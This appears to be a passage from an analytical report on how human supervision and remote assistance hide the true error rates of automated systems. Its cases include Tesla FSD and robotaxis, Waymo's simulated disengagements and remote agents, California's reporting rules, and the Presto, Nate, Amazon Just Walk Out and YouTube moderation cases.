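Part of this checks out. Motorhead puts the share of FSD miles driven off highways at 36% in Tesla's November 2025 report and 42% in October 2026. The first figure is close to the 37% in Tesla's European data. But at the 2025 crash rates for each type of road, the increase in off-highway driving alone would raise the overall rate of major collisions by about 7%.

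The crash counts are harder to reconcile. Motorhead's figures imply about 145 airbag crashes off highways in the first nine months of 2025, while Tesla's own data show 240 for FSD alone in the first ten months. Motorhead's count should be the higher one because it includes Autopilot and uses a longer time window, so either the two sources classify roads differently or some crashes are missing from one of them. The 950 also can't be converted into a rate without mileage for Autopilot and FSD together. Motorhead could be right about the trend, but these numbers don't establish it.

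### Tesla's robotaxis with and without monitors

Tesla's robotaxi service looks like a natural experiment, because the company first ran it with safety monitors in the front seat and then began to remove them on 22 January 2026. Motorhead counts the crashes in the federal reports up to September 2026:

| | With a monitor | Without a monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Reported crashes | 19 | 24 |
| Miles | Not given | Nearly 2 million |
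| Crashes per million miles | Unknown | About 12 |

The mileage for the cars without monitors agrees with the nearly 3.2 million kilometres that 苏 reports from Tesla's results. The crash count for the monitored cars comes without a mileage. They crashed more often per mile than the cars without monitors only if they drove less than about 1.6 million miles.

Even with that number, the comparison would be unfair. The driverless cars mostly ran later, with newer software, and Tesla presumably removed monitors first where it trusted the cars most. Remote staff also sometimes drive these cars, so even the driverless record doesn't measure how the software performs without human help.

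A simple comparison of crashes in Tesla's new Cybercab, a car built for driverless service, could wrongly suggest that test drivers make it more dangerous, because Tesla gives them the dangerous tests. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) describes eight crashes in about two months after Cybercab rides began in Austin on 3 September 2026. According to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, four happened in driverless service at about 5 mph or less. The two with reported injuries happened in high-speed trials with a test driver on board.

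Crash counts here also depend on how a crash is defined. On 22 July 2026, Tesla told investors that its robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 miles without supervision and with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Motorhead counts three driverless crashes a month from May to July. Both can be true if none of those crashes was notable, because NHTSA requires reports of much milder crashes for driverless systems than for driver assistance. For example, The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* reproduces a crash report from Dallas in which a robotaxi drove over a pothole at 29 mph and a passenger afterwards reported seeking medical care.

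Driverless crashes per mile seem to have fallen, perhaps by half, after Tesla's July announcement, although with so few crashes the fall could be chance. There were 15 driverless crashes in August and September, which the newsletter Motorhead describes as a surge, but the cars drove about four times as far between the announcement and the end of September as they had before it. Motorhead's claim that robotaxi crashes grew faster than miles therefore seems wrong.

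### Counting disengagements

Crash counts leave out the crashes that the driver prevents, so one solution is to count takeovers instead. California used to require companies testing automated vehicles to report their disengagements, and people often ranked the technology by miles per disengagement. Counting takeovers would work well in the example at the start of this section, because the driver takes over in time in 999 of every 1,000 dangerous situations, so the number of takeovers is almost exactly the number of dangerous situations.

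The trouble is that drivers also take over when there is no danger. Imagine two fleets whose software gets into one dangerous situation per 1,000 miles:

| | Cautious drivers | Bold drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of dangerous situations rescued | 99.9% | 90% |
| Unnecessary takeovers per 1,000 miles | 9 | 0 |
| Disengagements per 1,000 miles | About 10 | 0.9 |
| Crashes per million miles | 1 | 100 |

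The bold fleet looks eleven times better when measured by disengagements, although its software is no better and it crashes a hundred times as often. A company could improve its figure by telling drivers to wait longer before taking over, which regulators should not encourage, or by testing on quiet, familiar roads. It could do either honestly, since it might have good reasons to start on easy roads or to discourage needless takeovers.

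Waymo and California's regulator disagreed about which disengagements the reports covered. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes California's definition as narrower than its own and limited to certain safety-relevant disengagements. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Final Statement of Reasons* says the old rule covered any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones. Since a leading company and the regulator read the same rule so differently, comparing companies' counts was probably never reliable.

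California adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, with some provisions taking effect later. The DMV dropped disengagement reports because they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies testing automated vehicles must instead report when a driver takes over because of a system failure, meaning a malfunction or deterioration that prevents the automated system from reliably doing its part of the driving. They no longer have to report takeovers made only as a precaution.

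Companies must also report hard braking, immobilised vehicles and miles travelled, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The immobilisation rule applies only to cars running without a driver, and covers cases where somebody has to step in and drive.

These reports should contain far less noise, and the mileage will make it possible to calculate rates. But the new definition may exclude some important errors. If every sensor and computer works normally and the car misjudges the speed of an approaching cyclist, a company could argue that nothing malfunctioned, even though the driver had to take over. Hard braking may reveal some of these cases, but not those in which an alert driver takes over early enough to avoid it. Hard braking can also be the right response to someone else's mistake.

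### Simulating what would have happened

A more direct method is to simulate the few seconds after each disengagement as if the driver had done nothing. Schwall and colleagues at the driverless-car company Waymo did this for 6.1 million miles that the company's cars drove around Phoenix, Arizona, in 2019 with trained operators behind the wheel. They also included 65,000 miles driven without an operator between January 2019 and September 2020.

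They started from the car's position, speed and sensor recordings at the moment of the takeover, and ran the driving software to see where the car would have gone. They used the version that was in the car at the time, because later versions had been improved using lessons from these same events. They then checked whether the simulated car would have overlapped with the recorded path of any other road user.

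An overlap doesn't necessarily mean a crash, because other people would have reacted. Suppose the car starts to slow for a pedestrian who isn't going to cross, and the operator takes over and keeps going. In the simulation the car slows down, and the recorded car behind seems to hit it. Its driver would probably have braked. So where paths overlapped, the researchers replaced the other person's recorded movement with a model of how people brake and swerve, and counted a contact only if one still occurred.

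In the simulation, more than 99.9% of disengagements led to no contact, and 29 led to contact. There must therefore have been more than 29,000 disengagements, or at least one every 210 miles or so. Counting them all as failures would have overstated the number of contacts by a factor of more than a thousand.

The final list has 47 contacts, 18 actual and 29 simulated, including trivial ones such as a pedestrian walking into a stationary car. Two of the simulated contacts also happened in reality, but would have been worse without the operator, according to the simulation. Not counting one crash in driverless operation, the cars had 19 real contacts with operators on board and would have had 46 without them. The operators therefore prevented 27 of the 46 contacts, or 59%, and the contact rate without them would have been about 2.4 times as high.

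This share varied widely with the kind of crash. Of 15 collisions at an angle, typically at junctions, 14 were simulated, meaning an operator had prevented them or made them less severe. Only two of 16 rear-end collisions were simulated. In nearly all 16, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and an operator waiting at a red light can do little about that. So even for one fleet in one city, a single rescue rate averages together dangers that operators can nearly always prevent and others that they rarely can.

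The simulated counts depend on the model of other people's behaviour. It gives one fixed response to each situation, while real drivers may be quicker, slower or looking at their phones. In one case, a car came towards the Waymo on the wrong side of the road at night. The researchers assumed that the other driver was too drunk or tired to swerve, so in the simulation the Waymo stopped and the other car hit it at 29 mph. If that driver had swerved in time, there might have been no crash. The counts could also be too low, since some of the thousands of disengagements with no simulated contact could have ended in a collision if somebody had been distracted.

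Waymo built these models itself and kept them proprietary, but it calibrated them on recordings of real crashes and near-crashes. It also tests cars on closed courses to check assumptions such as how hard they brake, according to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020). The simulations covered only the first impact, and none of the 47 contacts was likely to cause severe injuries. Schwall and colleagues say that 6.1 million miles is too little to estimate how often severe crashes would happen.

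The results describe Waymo's software in 2019 on roads with speed limits of up to 45 mph, so they are outdated as a measure of the company's cars, but they still help interpret Tesla's figures. If Tesla owners prevented 59% of FSD's major collisions, FSD alone would have had about 925 in the 2025 data, compared with about 750 for manual drivers on the same mix of roads. Waymo's operators had training and good driving records, and the company monitored them for drowsiness, so ordinary owners may well prevent a smaller share. But FSD may also make more of the kinds of mistakes that an attentive person can easily correct. Tesla could estimate the share more precisely by simulating its customers' takeovers in the same way.

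## Driverless vehicles that ask remote staff for help

A driverless car has nobody on board to take the wheel just before a crash, so its crash record depends far more on the software than a supervised Tesla's does. Remote staff, who may be thousands of miles away, still help these cars, mostly when the software cannot determine how to continue. Without that help, many cars might stop in the road, and the crash rate would barely reflect those stops.

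Much of the public information about this help comes from letters that seven companies wrote to US senator Ed Markey in February and March 2026. Markey had asked Waymo, Tesla, Zoox, Motional, May Mobility, Nuro and Aurora how their remote staff work and how often they intervene. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, compares the staff who support Aurora's driverless trucks with the dispatchers who advise human truckers. In *Advice, not control* (2026), Waymo objects to a comparison with aircraft dispatchers, who follow a flight from start to finish, because Waymo's staff don't continuously monitor any vehicle.

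### How a session works

A session starts when the vehicle's software sends a request. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a request to identify the closed lane at a construction site where the cones stand in an unusual pattern. Waymo's system sends the request to an available agent who has passed the test for that type of question. Some requests are more routine, such as checking whether the car is empty or clean.

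The agent sees live video from the car's exterior cameras and a 3D picture of what the software has detected around the car. The agent can also rewind the video to see how the situation developed.

A remote agent can answer a car's question with yes or no, mark a lane as closed, or ask the car to use a particular lane. In the most complicated cases, the agent can propose a path. Motional's cars instead stop and send the agent a plan of their own. The agent approves it or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get around a blocked pick-up area.

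The software then checks the advice against what its sensors detect, and may reject it or wait. In one of Waymo's examples, an agent suggested a route, but the car waited because a cyclist was about to ride through it. All seven companies told Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice.

The car keeps control while it waits for a remote agent to answer. According to Waymo's letter to Markey, an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, and the software resolves the vast majority of its requests before the agent replies. For example, a blocked lane may clear while the car waits.

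If remote staff don't answer and the car can't resolve the problem itself, it should stop somewhere safe. Waymo's cars look for a place to pull over if they lose the connection, and Aurora's trucks would leave the freeway. A car that still can't continue has to wait for staff to come and drive it away. Slow answers matter most when many cars need help at once, as many did during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025.

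### Advice and remote driving

In *remote driving*, somebody off-site steers, brakes and accelerates the vehicle. Of the seven companies, only Tesla said that it allows this. In its letter, Tesla describes remote driving as a last resort for moving a car out of a bad position. Staff can take control only when the car is stopped or nearly stopped, and can drive it at up to 10 mph.

Waymo has a tool that lets a specially trained agent move a car forward at 2 mph, with the steering at a fixed angle, if it has stopped in a lane next to the shoulder of a fast road. Waymo said in February 2026 that nobody had used the tool outside training.

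The distinction matters when judging *latency*, the time a signal takes to travel between the vehicle and the office. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, which summarises the investigation, gives these one-way figures:

| Company | Latency in milliseconds |
|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 (worst case 500) |
| Waymo | 150 from US offices, 250 from abroad |
| Nuro | 200 |
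| Motional | 300 from the vehicle, 80 back to it |
| Zoox | Worst case 333 |
| Aurora and Tesla | Not given |

Markey's office considers the spread a serious risk and cites research suggesting that a latency of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car at 35 mph travels almost five metres in that time, so a remote driver could easily brake too late. But an agent who gives advice needs seconds to look at the scene and answer, so an extra tenth of a second makes little difference. The greater danger is that the scene changes during those seconds and the car doesn't detect that the advice is out of date.

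Markey's office points out that pulling over when the connection to remote staff fails is safe only if the car can find a suitable place without help, and that the car may have asked for help because it was already in a difficult situation.

### The number that every company withheld

Markey asked each of the seven companies how many sessions it had per mile or per trip, and how often human input in those sessions changed the vehicle's driving plan. None answered either question.

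Most of the companies cited commercial secrecy as a reason not to disclose how often their vehicles request help. Waymo argued that the figures would reveal its engineering progress to competitors, and Nuro added concerns about security and privacy. Aurora wrote only that the frequency "varies". May Mobility argued, more substantively, that companies don't count sessions in a standard way, so the numbers aren't comparable and could mislead. Waymo likewise argued that the raw number of requests isn't material to understanding how its software performs, because its cars may request help even when they could confidently proceed.

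Motional disclosed that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote-assistance sessions in 2022 and about 6% by 2026. This suggests that the cars got much better at driving around such obstacles, but the percentages don't show the total number of sessions. The share would also have fallen if the cars had started requesting help far more often for other reasons.

Senator Markey's office says that frequent remote help would undermine the companies' claims about autonomy. In Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), Markey accuses the companies of "a stunning lack of transparency" and urges federal safety officials to investigate.

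Both sides are partly right. To see why the number of requests could mislead, imagine two fleets that get stuck equally often:

| Per 1,000 miles | Cars that ask early | Cars that ask late |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 200 | 20 |
| Requests the software resolves before anyone answers | 190 | 10 |
| Times the car could not have continued alone | 10 | 10 |

The first fleet sends ten times as many requests, but its cars need help no more often. It may well be safer, because its cars request help before acting. If regulators ranked companies by requests per mile, a company could improve its rank by making its cars request help less often, much as companies in California could lower their disengagement counts if their safety drivers waited longer before taking over.

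The number would also leave out errors the software made without asking for help, so a fleet that never asked could have either excellent or badly overconfident software.

Still, the companies' objections don't justify publishing nothing. Waymo argues that the number of requests isn't material, but in the same reply it attributes a falling rate of requests per mile to improvements in its software. Within one company, such a trend is quite informative if the rules for sending a request stay the same. Markey's second question, about how often the human input made a difference, largely answers May Mobility's objection. Even that figure isn't the same as how often the car needed help, since an agent may suggest a quicker route to a car that would have found its own way.

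Waymo says its software resolves most requests alone, but that doesn't show how many requests are left for people to answer. In February 2026, Waymo reported that its cars drove four million miles a week. If they sent a request every five miles and resolved 90% of them without an answer, people would still answer 80,000 requests a week.

The staffing figures put only a loose limit on how often vehicles ask for help. Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 vehicles and 400,000 trips a week, or no more than about 1.8 minutes of staff time per trip. That would be enough for several short sessions on every trip, but agents could also be spending most of their shifts waiting.

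Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors has since closed, was more open. In 2023 it disclosed that its cars started a remote-assistance session every four to five miles, and that they received assistance 2% to 4% of the time. The first figure makes the fleet seem much less autonomous than the second does. If the cars averaged 10 mph, which is a guess, sessions lasted about 30 to 70 seconds on average.

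Cruise's figures show that a company can publish two measures of assistance, and that readers need both. But the figures are too old to be much use for judging today's cars, and they don't separate requests that a person had to answer from those the software resolved.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo reports in its letter that, over their first 127 million miles without a driver, its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. The figure measures the cars together with everyone who supported them, so it doesn't isolate any contribution from remote staff.

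Remote staff probably do very little to prevent collisions, because their help comes too slowly. At 35 mph, a car travels about 47 metres in three seconds. If a child runs out from between parked cars, the car will have stopped or hit the child before a remote agent has understood the scene. Waymo writes that its cars' requests for help aren't designed for real-time collision avoidance, and that the software does all the braking and swerving.

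The NTSB reports that a Waymo travelling at 17 mph in Santa Monica, California, braked but struck a student on foot, causing minor injuries. A remote agent in Michigan had no part in the braking, and called the emergency services and directed the car to the kerb only after the collision.

A rough calculation supports this. If remote staff had prevented half of the serious crashes that Waymo's cars would otherwise have had, the cars alone would have had twice as many, which is still 80% fewer than human drivers. Staff would have had to prevent nine in ten for the cars alone to be no safer than human drivers. By contrast, Tesla's supervising drivers, who sit in the car with their hands near the wheel, would need to prevent only about half of FSD's major collisions to account for its advantage over manual driving.

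Remote staff may still prevent some crashes indirectly. An agent who tells a car which lane is closed keeps it from having to merge at the last moment, and one who frees a car blocking a lane removes an obstacle that someone else might hit. Such help seems unlikely to prevent nine in ten serious crashes, but nobody outside Waymo can measure its effect.

There are other reasons to be cautious about the 90% figure. Waymo calculated it and also chose where its cars drive. The company opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025, so most of these miles were probably on city streets. And 127 million miles is too few to compare deaths. Americans drive roughly 3.3 trillion miles a year and about 40,000 people die on the roads, which works out to only one or two deaths per 127 million miles.

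The figure is also becoming outdated. At four million miles a week, Waymo's cars will more than double their total distance between February and December 2026. However, unlike some companies, Waymo doesn't ask the regulator to withhold its crash descriptions, so outsiders can read them. The reduction in serious crashes is too large for these caveats to explain easily, and it is much better evidence about the software than Tesla's figures for FSD.

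The crash record can't show how often the cars fail to continue driving. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes a police officer who had to move a Waymo away from the scene of a shooting. The officer took about 30 seconds to get in, then almost a minute, while talking to Waymo, to switch off the automated system and drive the car into a nearby parking garage. Waymo says the whole episode took less than three minutes.

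Three minutes can be a long time for a car to block the way in an emergency. But there was no collision, so this trip would count as a success in a crash rate. California's new reports on immobilised vehicles should make such cases visible.

Without remote help, a Waymo would therefore probably have a similar rate of serious crashes but complete fewer trips. The published data are not enough to calculate how many fewer, because they don't separate trips completed with an agent's help from those completed without it.

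### Wrong advice about a school bus

Remote staff can also introduce errors. In the Austin school-bus case, a car that had correctly stopped drove on because a remote agent answered its query about the bus incorrectly.

This casts doubt on the companies' assurance that their software will ignore dangerous advice, as Markey's office points out. The assurance probably holds for some kinds of advice but not others. If an agent proposes a path with a cyclist in it, the car's sensors can detect the conflict. In Austin, the agent was answering a factual question that the software could not reliably answer itself, so the software had no independent way to check the agent's answer.

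Markey's office asks whether the agent held a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered an outdated picture. About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines with local licences, an arrangement none of the other six companies allows. But according to the NTSB, this agent was in Novi, Michigan, so the case is poor evidence against overseas staff. An outdated picture also seems an unlikely explanation, because the bus still had its stop arms out when the car drove past.

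Five other vehicles passed the bus during the same stop, four of them before the agent answered. The agent may have concluded from this that the bus was no longer loading, though the NTSB hasn't yet determined the cause. Human drivers also often wrongly pass stopped buses, so a fair comparison would need their error rate as well as Waymo's.

The software had made similar errors without any known help from staff. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo describes cars that stopped for a school bus and then drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. Waymo told the regulator about the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December 2025, a month before the Austin case.

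A driverless car can illegally pass a loading school bus because of an error by its software or by the remote agent meant to help it, and a count of illegal passes doesn't distinguish the two. Waymo could distinguish them, because it logs every interaction with an agent and scores its agents on whether their answers were correct. If it published how often those answers were wrong, outsiders could estimate the rate of wrongful correction, which none of the seven companies gave in their replies.

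### Freeway construction zones

A remote agent can't address an error if the car never asks for help. Waymo's trouble on freeways in 2026 may be an example, but the evidence is incomplete.

The Washington Times (2026) lists the incidents that led to the first recall. In the Phoenix area, Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs and into construction zones once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven cars drove between lane-closure cones on 18 May. Waymo stopped its freeway rides that month and recalled 3,871 vehicles to change their software.

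The rides resumed in late July, but the problem came back. Popa (2026), in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*, reports that three cars drove into a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. The next day, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from all freeways in the state, effective 11 November, citing "recurring incursions" despite an earlier restriction and attempts to fix the problem.

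The department called the cars an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Waymo then paused freeway driving across the country, which it had allowed in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Later in the month it recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles twice, once for entering closed freeway lanes and once for failing to stay stopped when police signalled by hand (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

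It is unclear whether any of these cars asked for help before entering a construction zone. The official description of the defect, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), doesn't mention remote assistance. It says the software either failed to recognise the construction zone or wrongly gave priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway.

If the software didn't recognise the zone, it made a confident error and had no reason to request help. A request was more plausible under the second cause, because the car may have detected the cones and driven between them anyway. But at 65 mph it would have travelled almost 90 metres in the three seconds before an answer arrived. A car that needs help can usually stop and wait on a city street, but stopping on a freeway is dangerous, so help on request is a much weaker safeguard there.

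All of a company's cars may run the same software, so a situation that misleads one is likely to mislead the next, as may have happened with the seven cars on 18 May. A person watching that stretch of freeway might have kept the later cars out after seeing the first one drive between the cones. Waymo's agents don't watch vehicles in this way, and they would have seen nothing unusual on their screens unless a car had sent a request.

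These errors barely affect the crash statistics either. Waymo told reporters that the November incidents on US 101 caused no collisions or injuries. Californian officials had good reason to act before somebody got hurt, because people were working on foot in such zones. But anyone relying on the crash rate and the number of requests would have seen little sign of the problem.

### Delivery robots and the share of distance

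Sidewalk robots also rely on remote staff. Woowa Brothers, which runs the South Korean food-delivery platform Baemin, uses about 20 robots to deliver groceries in Seoul's Gangnam district. It announced on 2 December 2026 that the robots cover 99.2% of their distance without human intervention.

The 99.2% figure comes from this company announcement, and there seems to be no published study behind it. The headline *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help* (Lee, 2026) presents it as a share of journeys, which would mean that only eight journeys in 1,000 needed help. The article itself correctly refers to distance, and *배민, 로봇 '딜리' 상용화 2년차…라이더 파트너로 키운다* (변, 2026) defines the figure as a share of the total distance driven.

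The two can be very far apart. Imagine 1,000 deliveries of 2 km each. The robots travel 2,000 km, and 0.8% of that, or 16 km, involves human help. The number of deliveries that need help depends on how far the robot moves each time a person steps in:

| Distance covered with help each time | Deliveries that need help | Deliveries completed alone |
|---|---|---|
| 16 metres | 1,000 | 0% |
| 80 metres | 200 | 80% |
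| 400 metres | 40 | 96% |

The table is based on the assumption of at most one intervention per delivery. In the first row, a person helps every robot across one road, and the company can still truthfully report 99.2%.

Share of distance understates how much help a robot needs because the difficult parts of a trip tend to be short. A robot may travel along an empty pavement for a kilometre and then need help at a crossing, a kerb or a badly parked scooter. If it stands still while somebody answers a question, the intervention may add nothing to the assisted distance. Cruise's share of time is better in this respect because it includes the time a vehicle spends waiting.

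Woowa Brothers also reports that remote interventions per delivery have fallen to about an eighth of their level when the service began in February 2025. This is the more useful measure, but the company did not give the starting rate. If it was four interventions per delivery, the service now needs one for every two deliveries, whereas a starting rate of 0.4 would mean about one for every 20.

Part of the fall may come from a change in supervision. At first, each operator watched two or three robots continuously. Now the system gives an operator a task only when it flags a robot as needing help, and one operator can be responsible for more than 20 robots. An operator who watches continuously will sometimes step in as a precaution and will catch some mistakes that the robot doesn't flag. Under the new system, both kinds of intervention disappear from the count, even if the robots drive as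 before.

The robots do seem to have improved, however. Between March 2025 and October 2026, the average distance per order rose by 17% and the average time from dispatch to customer pickup fell by 17%, so the robots covered about 40% more ground per minute. That would be hard to achieve if they often stood waiting for help, though faster loading or higher speeds could explain some of the gain. In an internal survey of about 1,400 users, 93% were satisfied with the service, but customers can't tell from an on-time delivery whether someone helped the robot along the way.

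## Deployments where the unassisted error rate became visible

The amount of human help behind an AI system sometimes becomes public because a regulator, a journalist or the company itself discloses what the workers did. It can also become apparent when the company reduces the human work and errors that people used to correct begin to reach users.

### Presto's drive-through orders

Presto Automation sold Presto Voice, a system that takes spoken orders at drive-through restaurants. In presentations in 2022 and early 2023, the company told investors that the system's "automated order completion" rate was 95% to 99% at its largest customer, and later that its "non-intervention" rate was above 95%. The company also claimed in five registration statements that Presto Voice eliminated human order taking.

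The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that these rates counted only interventions by restaurant staff. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), Presto also relied on off-site workers, mainly in the Philippines and India. The first version of its own technology, which it began to deploy in September 2022, transcribed the customer's speech for one of these workers, who entered the order. It couldn't process any orders without them. A more advanced version, which Presto began testing in June 2023, could complete some orders alone, but people still entered about 70% of orders.

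The largest customer's restaurants used a different company's speech technology, and Presto passed on that supplier's numbers without checking them. Even if the 95% figure had been accurate for those restaurants, it would have been no evidence about Presto's own software.

In January 2022, one Presto executive wrote to another that with humans in the loop "accuracy is not a major concern". A year later, an executive objected that the company was telling investors about accuracy above 95% without disclosing that "AI is doing NONE of the work". In August 2023, according to Gizmodo's *The Secret Behind AI Drive-Thrus?*, Presto was still claiming that the system took over 95% of orders "without any human intervention".

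Presto corrected the record in filings between October and December 2023, after it learned that the SEC was investigating. It disclosed the off-site workers and how many of the orders they handled. It also reported that, across restaurants with its own technology, an average of 85% of orders needed no intervention by restaurant staff, and that only some restaurants reached 95%.

So staff stepped in on about 15% of orders even though off-site workers had already entered most or all of them. The 15% roughly indicates how often the combined system failed, although staff may sometimes have stepped in for other reasons and will have missed some wrong orders. It isn't the software's error rate, and neither is the 70%, because workers may have entered many orders that the software had understood correctly.

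Presto settled in January 2025 without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC ordered the company to stop violating the law but imposed no fine, after considering its poor finances and its cooperation. Nasdaq had suspended trading in Presto's shares the previous August. *Presto Automation Transitions to Presto Phoenix* (Mira, 2025) reports that a group of investors bought the company's assets in December 2024, put in $18 million and kept Presto Voice running under the new company name.

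### Nate's shopping app

Presto's software did part of the work, but US authorities allege that Nate, a shopping app, had no working AI for its main task. The app was supposed to let people buy from any online shop with a single tap, while AI chose the size, filled in the address and paid.

In February 2020, an investor asked Albert Saniger, the founder of Nate, for the company's "failure rate today in terms of when a human needs to get involved". According to the complaint that the SEC (2025) filed in April 2025, Saniger replied that the automation succeeded 93% to 97% of the time, and more than 99% of the time for Nate's target customers and shops. The SEC alleges that people were completing virtually every order by hand. In June 2021, an employee told Saniger that the automation rate was "essentially zero".

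In *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre made the purchases. It also alleges that Saniger restricted access to the internal dashboard showing the automation rate and told employees to keep the rate secret.

One investor had an employee test the app by buying something, and the purchase went through. This showed only that the software and workers together could complete a purchase, and the SEC alleges that engineers stood by during demonstrations to make sure they did. Speed might have better revealed the manual work, since Saniger claimed an average of ten seconds per order and manual purchases took much longer. However, Nate allegedly kept a "VIP" list of potential investors so that workers could complete their orders promptly.

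From autumn 2021, Nate's app completed a significant share of orders automatically, using bots that worked only on websites they had been set up for. In its earlier pitch to investors, Nate had criticised such bots for crashing whenever a shop changed its design.

Saniger raised more than $42 million. After the technology news outlet The Information questioned Nate's use of AI in June 2022, he allegedly still maintained that people completed purchases only in certain "edge cases", according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's analysis *The First Real Test* (2026). Nate failed to raise more money and dissolved in January 2023, and its investors lost tens of millions of dollars.

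Saniger faces one criminal count of securities fraud and one of wire fraud, as well as the SEC's civil case. He pleaded not guilty to the criminal charges, according to a December 2025 MLex report, *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges*. Quinn Emanuel's analysis of June 2026 describes both cases as still at an early stage, with a status conference in the criminal case due on 5 November 2026. No court has yet ruled on whether the allegations are true.

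### Amazon's Just Walk Out shops

Amazon's Just Walk Out technology uses cameras and shelf sensors to determine what each customer takes and charges for it without a checkout. The Information reported in May 2023 that Amazon had more than 1,000 people in India working on the system as of mid-2022. Their jobs included labelling footage to train the software and double-checking some transactions, according to The Information's *What's Behind Headlines About Amazon's 'Just Walk Out' Feature* (2024).

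Retail Insight Network quotes the reporter's figure of about 700 human reviews per 1,000 sales in May 2022, against an internal target of 20 to 50. According to Scientific American, the figure came from an anonymous source who had worked on the technology.

Few people noticed the report until April 2024, when Amazon said it was removing the technology from 28 Amazon Fresh and two Whole Foods shops in the United States. Headlines then spread the idea that workers in India had been watching shoppers live. Amazon (2024) called this untrue and said its staff label shopping data to improve the software but don't watch live video to produce receipts.

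In an interview for *Amazon’s co-inventor of ‘Just Walk Out’ tech* (Del Rey, 2024), co-inventor Dilip Kumar said people check some sales before the customer gets a receipt, mainly those on which the software's confidence is low. They also check a small sample to measure accuracy, because "the system that is generating the output can't audit itself". Kumar said the vast majority of receipts go out automatically, but Amazon won't publish the percentage.

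Kumar also said that staff had tagged a significant portion of early transactions in the large shops, but did so to train the software, not while it was producing receipts. When asked about the figure of 700 in 1,000, Kumar said it sounded high and denied that it applied to receipts.

These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggested. In both, people labelled footage and checked some sales, and reviewing a recording doesn't require watching customers live. The accounts differ mainly on how many of the reviews could change a receipt. If nearly all were for training, they had little short-term effect on customers' bills, but if most were checks on receipts, the software was getting a lot of human help.

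Even then, 700 reviews per 1,000 sales could mean that people reviewed fewer than 70% of sales, because a large basket might need several reviews. If each reviewed sale needed seven, the 700 reviews would cover only 100 sales. We also don't know how many reviews found a mistake. Amazon could calculate the software's own error rate from its accuracy sample if it chose the sales at random and recorded each result before anyone corrected it.

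Amazon's removal of Just Walk Out from its grocery shops isn't good evidence of a high error rate either. Retail Insight Network says Amazon dropped the technology because labelling took too much work for too little improvement. Kumar said it was because people on big shopping trips want a running total and their coupons, which Amazon's smart carts provide. The carts are also cheaper. Human labour may still have played a part, because an Amazon spokesman said planned changes to the shops' layout and products would have required significant retraining. At the time, Amazon was still expanding Just Walk Out in smaller places such as airports and stadiums, and more than 140 locations run by other companies had it.

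### YouTube's automated removals in 2020

YouTube normally used software to flag videos that might break its rules, and people checked most of them before removal. In March 2020, the Covid-19 pandemic forced the company to send many reviewers home at short notice. YouTube announced that the software would remove more videos without a human check, and warned that some of those videos would not have broken any rules.

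YouTube's transparency reports give the figures for the quarter that included the change and for the one after it:

| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | About 166,000 | About 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated after an appeal | About 41,000 | About 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |
| Reinstated videos as a share of removals | 0.7% | 1.4% |

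Video reinstatements roughly quadrupled while removals less than doubled, so the software was almost certainly making mistakes that reviewers would have stopped. The comparison probably understates the change slightly, because the first quarter already included two weeks of reduced review.

But YouTube also lowered its threshold for removing videos. In a blog post that August, it explained that it could have limited removals to what its remaining reviewers could handle, but chose instead to remove more videos that might be harmful. For violent extremism and child safety, it knowingly accepted lower accuracy, and removals more than tripled. Some of the extra mistakes therefore came from the new threshold. With its old settings, the same software might have made fewer wrong removals without reviewers, but it would also have left more harmful videos online.

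Appeals are a poor measure of how often the software was wrong, because the owners of about 97% of the removed videos didn't appeal. If none of those removals was a mistake, only 1.4% of all removals were wrong. That estimate is far too low, since many people won't bother to appeal over a video that few had watched. If the unappealed removals were wrong as often as the appealed ones, about 50% of all removals, or 5.7 million videos, were mistakes. That is probably far too high, because spammers have little reason to appeal when they can upload the same video again.

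People's willingness to appeal may also have changed. When software removed a video without human review, YouTube generally didn't issue a strike, a penalty that can lead to the loss of a channel, so owners had less reason to appeal. But the company had also warned publicly that it would make more mistakes, which could have encouraged appeals. Appeals also can't reveal harmful videos that the software left up.

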